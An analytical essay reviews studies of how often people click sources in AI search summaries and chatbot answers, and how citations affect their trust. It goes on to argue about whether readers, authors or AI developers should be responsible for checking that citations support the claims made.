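The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 US adults let researchers record their browsing. About 18 percent of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when there was a summary and 15 percent when there wasn't.

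The 1 percent figure includes only the first three links in each summary, and only if the cited page was the next one the person visited. The researchers also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

The gap between 8 and 15 percent doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicking. Google shows summaries more often for questions, and people who ask questions may only want a quick answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). They found that the difference remained after they controlled for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but they make no causal claim.

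An experiment has since provided better evidence that the summaries cause people to click less. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US Chrome users and had them install an extension that removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.61 times without it and 0.38 times with it, a fall of 38 percent. A later article in ProMarket gives the fall as 39.8 percent. People who lost the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. The paper is a preliminary draft. It counts clicks on all unpaid links on the page, so it doesn't show how many people opened the cited ones.

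People follow links to other websites even less often from chatbots. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, and found that people followed a link to an outside site in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Some of the ChatGPT sessions involved no web search, so there may have been no source to open. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Both figures could be right, since someone who clicks occasionally can be counted among that one in four but adds little to the share of sessions.

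Newspaper readers behaved differently. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 people who searched the Washington Post's website in late 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five Post articles. The share of searches followed by a click on a cited article was 14 percentage points higher in this group. These people had come to the site to read articles, so they had more reason to click than someone who asks Google a quick question.

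### Clicking and checking

A parent who opens Okafor's trial may be checking the answer or may only want to know what dose the residents took. Lee and colleagues point out that a click can mean either. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news readers, 44 percent of chatbot users who clicked through said they wanted to verify facts, and 51 percent wanted more detail, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Only 4 percent of all respondents said they often or always click from chatbots to the original sources, but the respondents included people who never use chatbots for news.

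People can also check an answer without clicking, by reading a quoted passage, asking a pharmacist or searching again, so click rates are a poor measure of how often people check answers. But probably few people check sources they never open.

In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people tended to verify a chatbot's answer when it contradicted their assumptions or when the stakes were high. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it misses errors that agree with what the reader already thinks. Someone who already believes that vitamin D prevents colds would have no reason to check an answer that said so.

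Wikipedia can tolerate lazy readers better than a chatbot can. Suppose that each reader has a 1 percent chance of checking a particular citation, independently of the others. If 500 people read the article, the chance that at least one of them checks is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

That reader can then correct the sentence for everybody. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, so the chance stays at 1 percent, and someone who finds an error can't correct it in other people's answers.

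### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five. For some of them, the software replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

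According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random. This is true only if the gain from having citations is larger than the loss from their being random, which the analysis estimates separately. Trust averaged 7.55 when participants had looked at the random citations and 7.73 when answers had no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

"Looking" in this experiment meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and they trusted those answers less. They chose which answers to check and may have doubted them already, so the result doesn't show that checking lowers trust. To test that, researchers would have to pick answers at random and make people check them.

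*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) gives stronger evidence that bad citations can persuade. In this larger, preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population, links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented. People who trusted AI search more also clicked more, yet spent less time evaluating the results. This suggests that people don't click mainly to check, since we would expect those with the most doubts to check more.

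Readers may trust an answer because they trust the source it cites. Participants in a study described by Columbia Journalism Review scanned the citations for familiar names such as CNN, often without clicking. One called this a "transitive property", meaning that anyone who trusts CNN can trust an answer that cites it. This reasoning works only if the answer reports CNN's story correctly.

More trust can help, though. If 80 of 100 answers are right and citations make a reader accept ten more of them at random, she gains, on average, eight right answers and two wrong ones. Citations make her better at spotting errors only if they raise her acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who had sources relied more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. The paper adds that junk sources or broken links presumably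 would not help.

These results can all be true. Good sources help people who look at them, but people who don't look also trust bad sources because of the reputation of good ones. In everyday use, most people rarely open sources, so citations probably increase trust more than they improve judgement.

In Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of AI search engines, the answers that people rated as more useful tended to have less accurate citations. One likely reason is that an engine that stays close to its sources' wording cites them accurately but may not answer the question. The audit covered only four early products, but it gives developers a reason not to judge citations by how much users like the answers.

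It is unclear how well the trust experiments apply to scientific claims. Ding's participants were paid two dollars to ask whatever they liked, and nothing depended on the answers. A parent with a sick child has much more reason to check, but she will also find an immunology paper harder to read than a news story.

### Making a check cheaper

Making sources easier to check can get more readers to check them. SciTrue, for example, shows the relevant passage so that readers don't have to search a whole paper.

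He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four ways of displaying sources. They had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US should permit the editing of human embryos' genes, with help from an AI assistant. Participants had to cite at least four sources. They could see each source's title, website and a snippet of its text, and could click to read more. The displays differed in where these details appeared:

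| Display | Times a participant opened a source | Total reading time | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list that participants had to unfold | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| A card that appeared under the mouse | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| Cards at the end of each answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Cards in a sidebar, level with the claim | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

On average, people who got the preview card under the mouse opened about one source but cited more than five. The requirement to cite four sources encouraged them to cite pages they hadn't opened, but Simkin and Roychowdhury suspected scientists of citing unread sources too. Making the preview easier to see may have reduced reading, since people could get a snippet without opening the page.

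The displays had no significant effect on trust. They did affect the essays, which a language model scored for critical thinking. Compared with the folding list, the sidebar lowered the overall score by 0.36 points but added 0.02 for each citation the assistant gave, so it came out ahead after about

0.36 / 0.02 = 18 citations.

A typical session had 26. The published coefficients are rounded, so the crossover point is approximate. He and Liu also didn't test whether any display helped people notice errors. A better test would give readers a mix of accurate citations and quotation errors, then count how many of each they reject.

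Marks on unsupported sentences need the same test because they could backfire. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. Readers of an AI answer might similarly assume that every unmarked sentence is well supported, even if the checker missed some unsupported ones.

Even a well-designed display doesn't help if the reader can't use the source. Peng and Feng distinguish between evidence that is technically available and evidence that the intended reader can follow with reasonable effort. Evidence in a paywalled paper in a foreign language is only technically available.

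### The reader, the author or the developer

According to The Decoder, Google has argued in a legal dispute that people can check the sources of its AI summaries themselves. One advantage of leaving this to readers is that they know what they will do with the answer, so they can skip the check if they are settling a bet or spend an hour on it if they are choosing a treatment.

DR Tulu's answers each contain about 36 citations, so a reader who spent half an hour on each source would need 18 hours to check them all. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking takes too much effort, a citation may act as a "stopping cue" that leads people to stop looking once they see it, but they have not tested this.

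arXiv and many journals put the burden on the author who publishes the text. This works better because the author has a reputation to lose, and one careful check protects every later reader. But nobody publishes most chatbot answers, so there is often no author between the model and the parent in the pharmacy. A. Shao, in *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), argues that people may be less likely to challenge AI errors because they lack an identifiable author.

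However, a company usually chose to offer the system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The chatbot's answer included a link to the page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The ruling shows that a link doesn't automatically make the reader responsible for catching an error. But this was a small claim about a company's own rules, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when a chatbot misreports a medical trial.

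### What developers promise and what they tell users

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave and separate terms for users. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both call for models to be honest and express uncertainty, but neither has a general rule against making claims without a source.

OpenAI and Anthropic leave checking to the user in their terms. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat the output as their only source of factual information, and to evaluate its accuracy before using or sharing it. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic tells users not to rely on an answer without independently confirming it, and warns that a detailed answer can look accurate when it isn't.

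These warnings are true, and Wikipedia has a similar disclaimer, but it also requires its editors to provide sources. A developer that displays citations as a reason to trust its product, while telling users in its terms to confirm everything themselves, benefits from the citations without taking responsibility for them. According to Shao, nobody yet knows how small disclaimers such as "AI may make mistakes" affect the public's trust.

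### The case for developer responsibility

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues argued that society should hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Laws against lying and fraud usually depend on what the speaker knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply to a language model. Evans and colleagues instead proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. They suggested that institutions could evaluate systems before release and rule on particular statements afterwards.

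For citations, this standard would become stricter as checking improves. Rao and colleagues' simple link checker removed most dead links, so a company that still sends users many invented ones has little excuse. Quotation errors are harder to catch, and a developer could reasonably let some through. Developers are also better placed than readers to fix errors, because correcting the system can improve millions of later answers instead of just one reader's.

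One objection is that checking every claim separately, as Vladika and colleagues did, takes far more computing, and much of it would go into answers whose readers didn't need the check. A developer could instead check every link, which takes little computing, and save the claim-by-claim checks for medical questions and others where a mistake could hurt someone. A company that releases a model for anyone to download can't check the model's answers, so that duty would have to fall on whoever runs the model for the public.

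Censorship is a more serious worry. If developers had to pay for every false statement, they would have good reason to remove disputed claims, including some that later turn out to be true, such as the claim that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that political interests could capture the institutions that decide what counts as true.

A narrower duty would avoid much of this danger. Developers could be responsible for whether a source exists and says what the answer claims, but not for whether the source is right. The system could then report an unpopular hypothesis as long as it described the research accurately, but it could also cite weak evidence such as Brandt's survey. Requiring it to describe the type of study would help, without giving anyone the power to ban the claim.

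Someone would still have to judge whether sources support claims, and developers have an interest in judging their own systems generously. Independent auditors could check a random sample instead. If they read 400 citations and found that 90 percent supported the claims attached to them, the true rate would probably lie within about 3 percentage points of that. At half an hour per citation, the audit would take 200 hours of work, which a large company could easily pay for. The auditors would disagree about some citations, as Hirsch's two graduate students did, so they would need a published procedure for settling disputes.

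Getting a fair sample would be harder. A developer that chose the questions could choose easy ones, so the citations should come from answers that real users received. But those conversations are private, and people who agree to share theirs may ask different questions from people who refuse.
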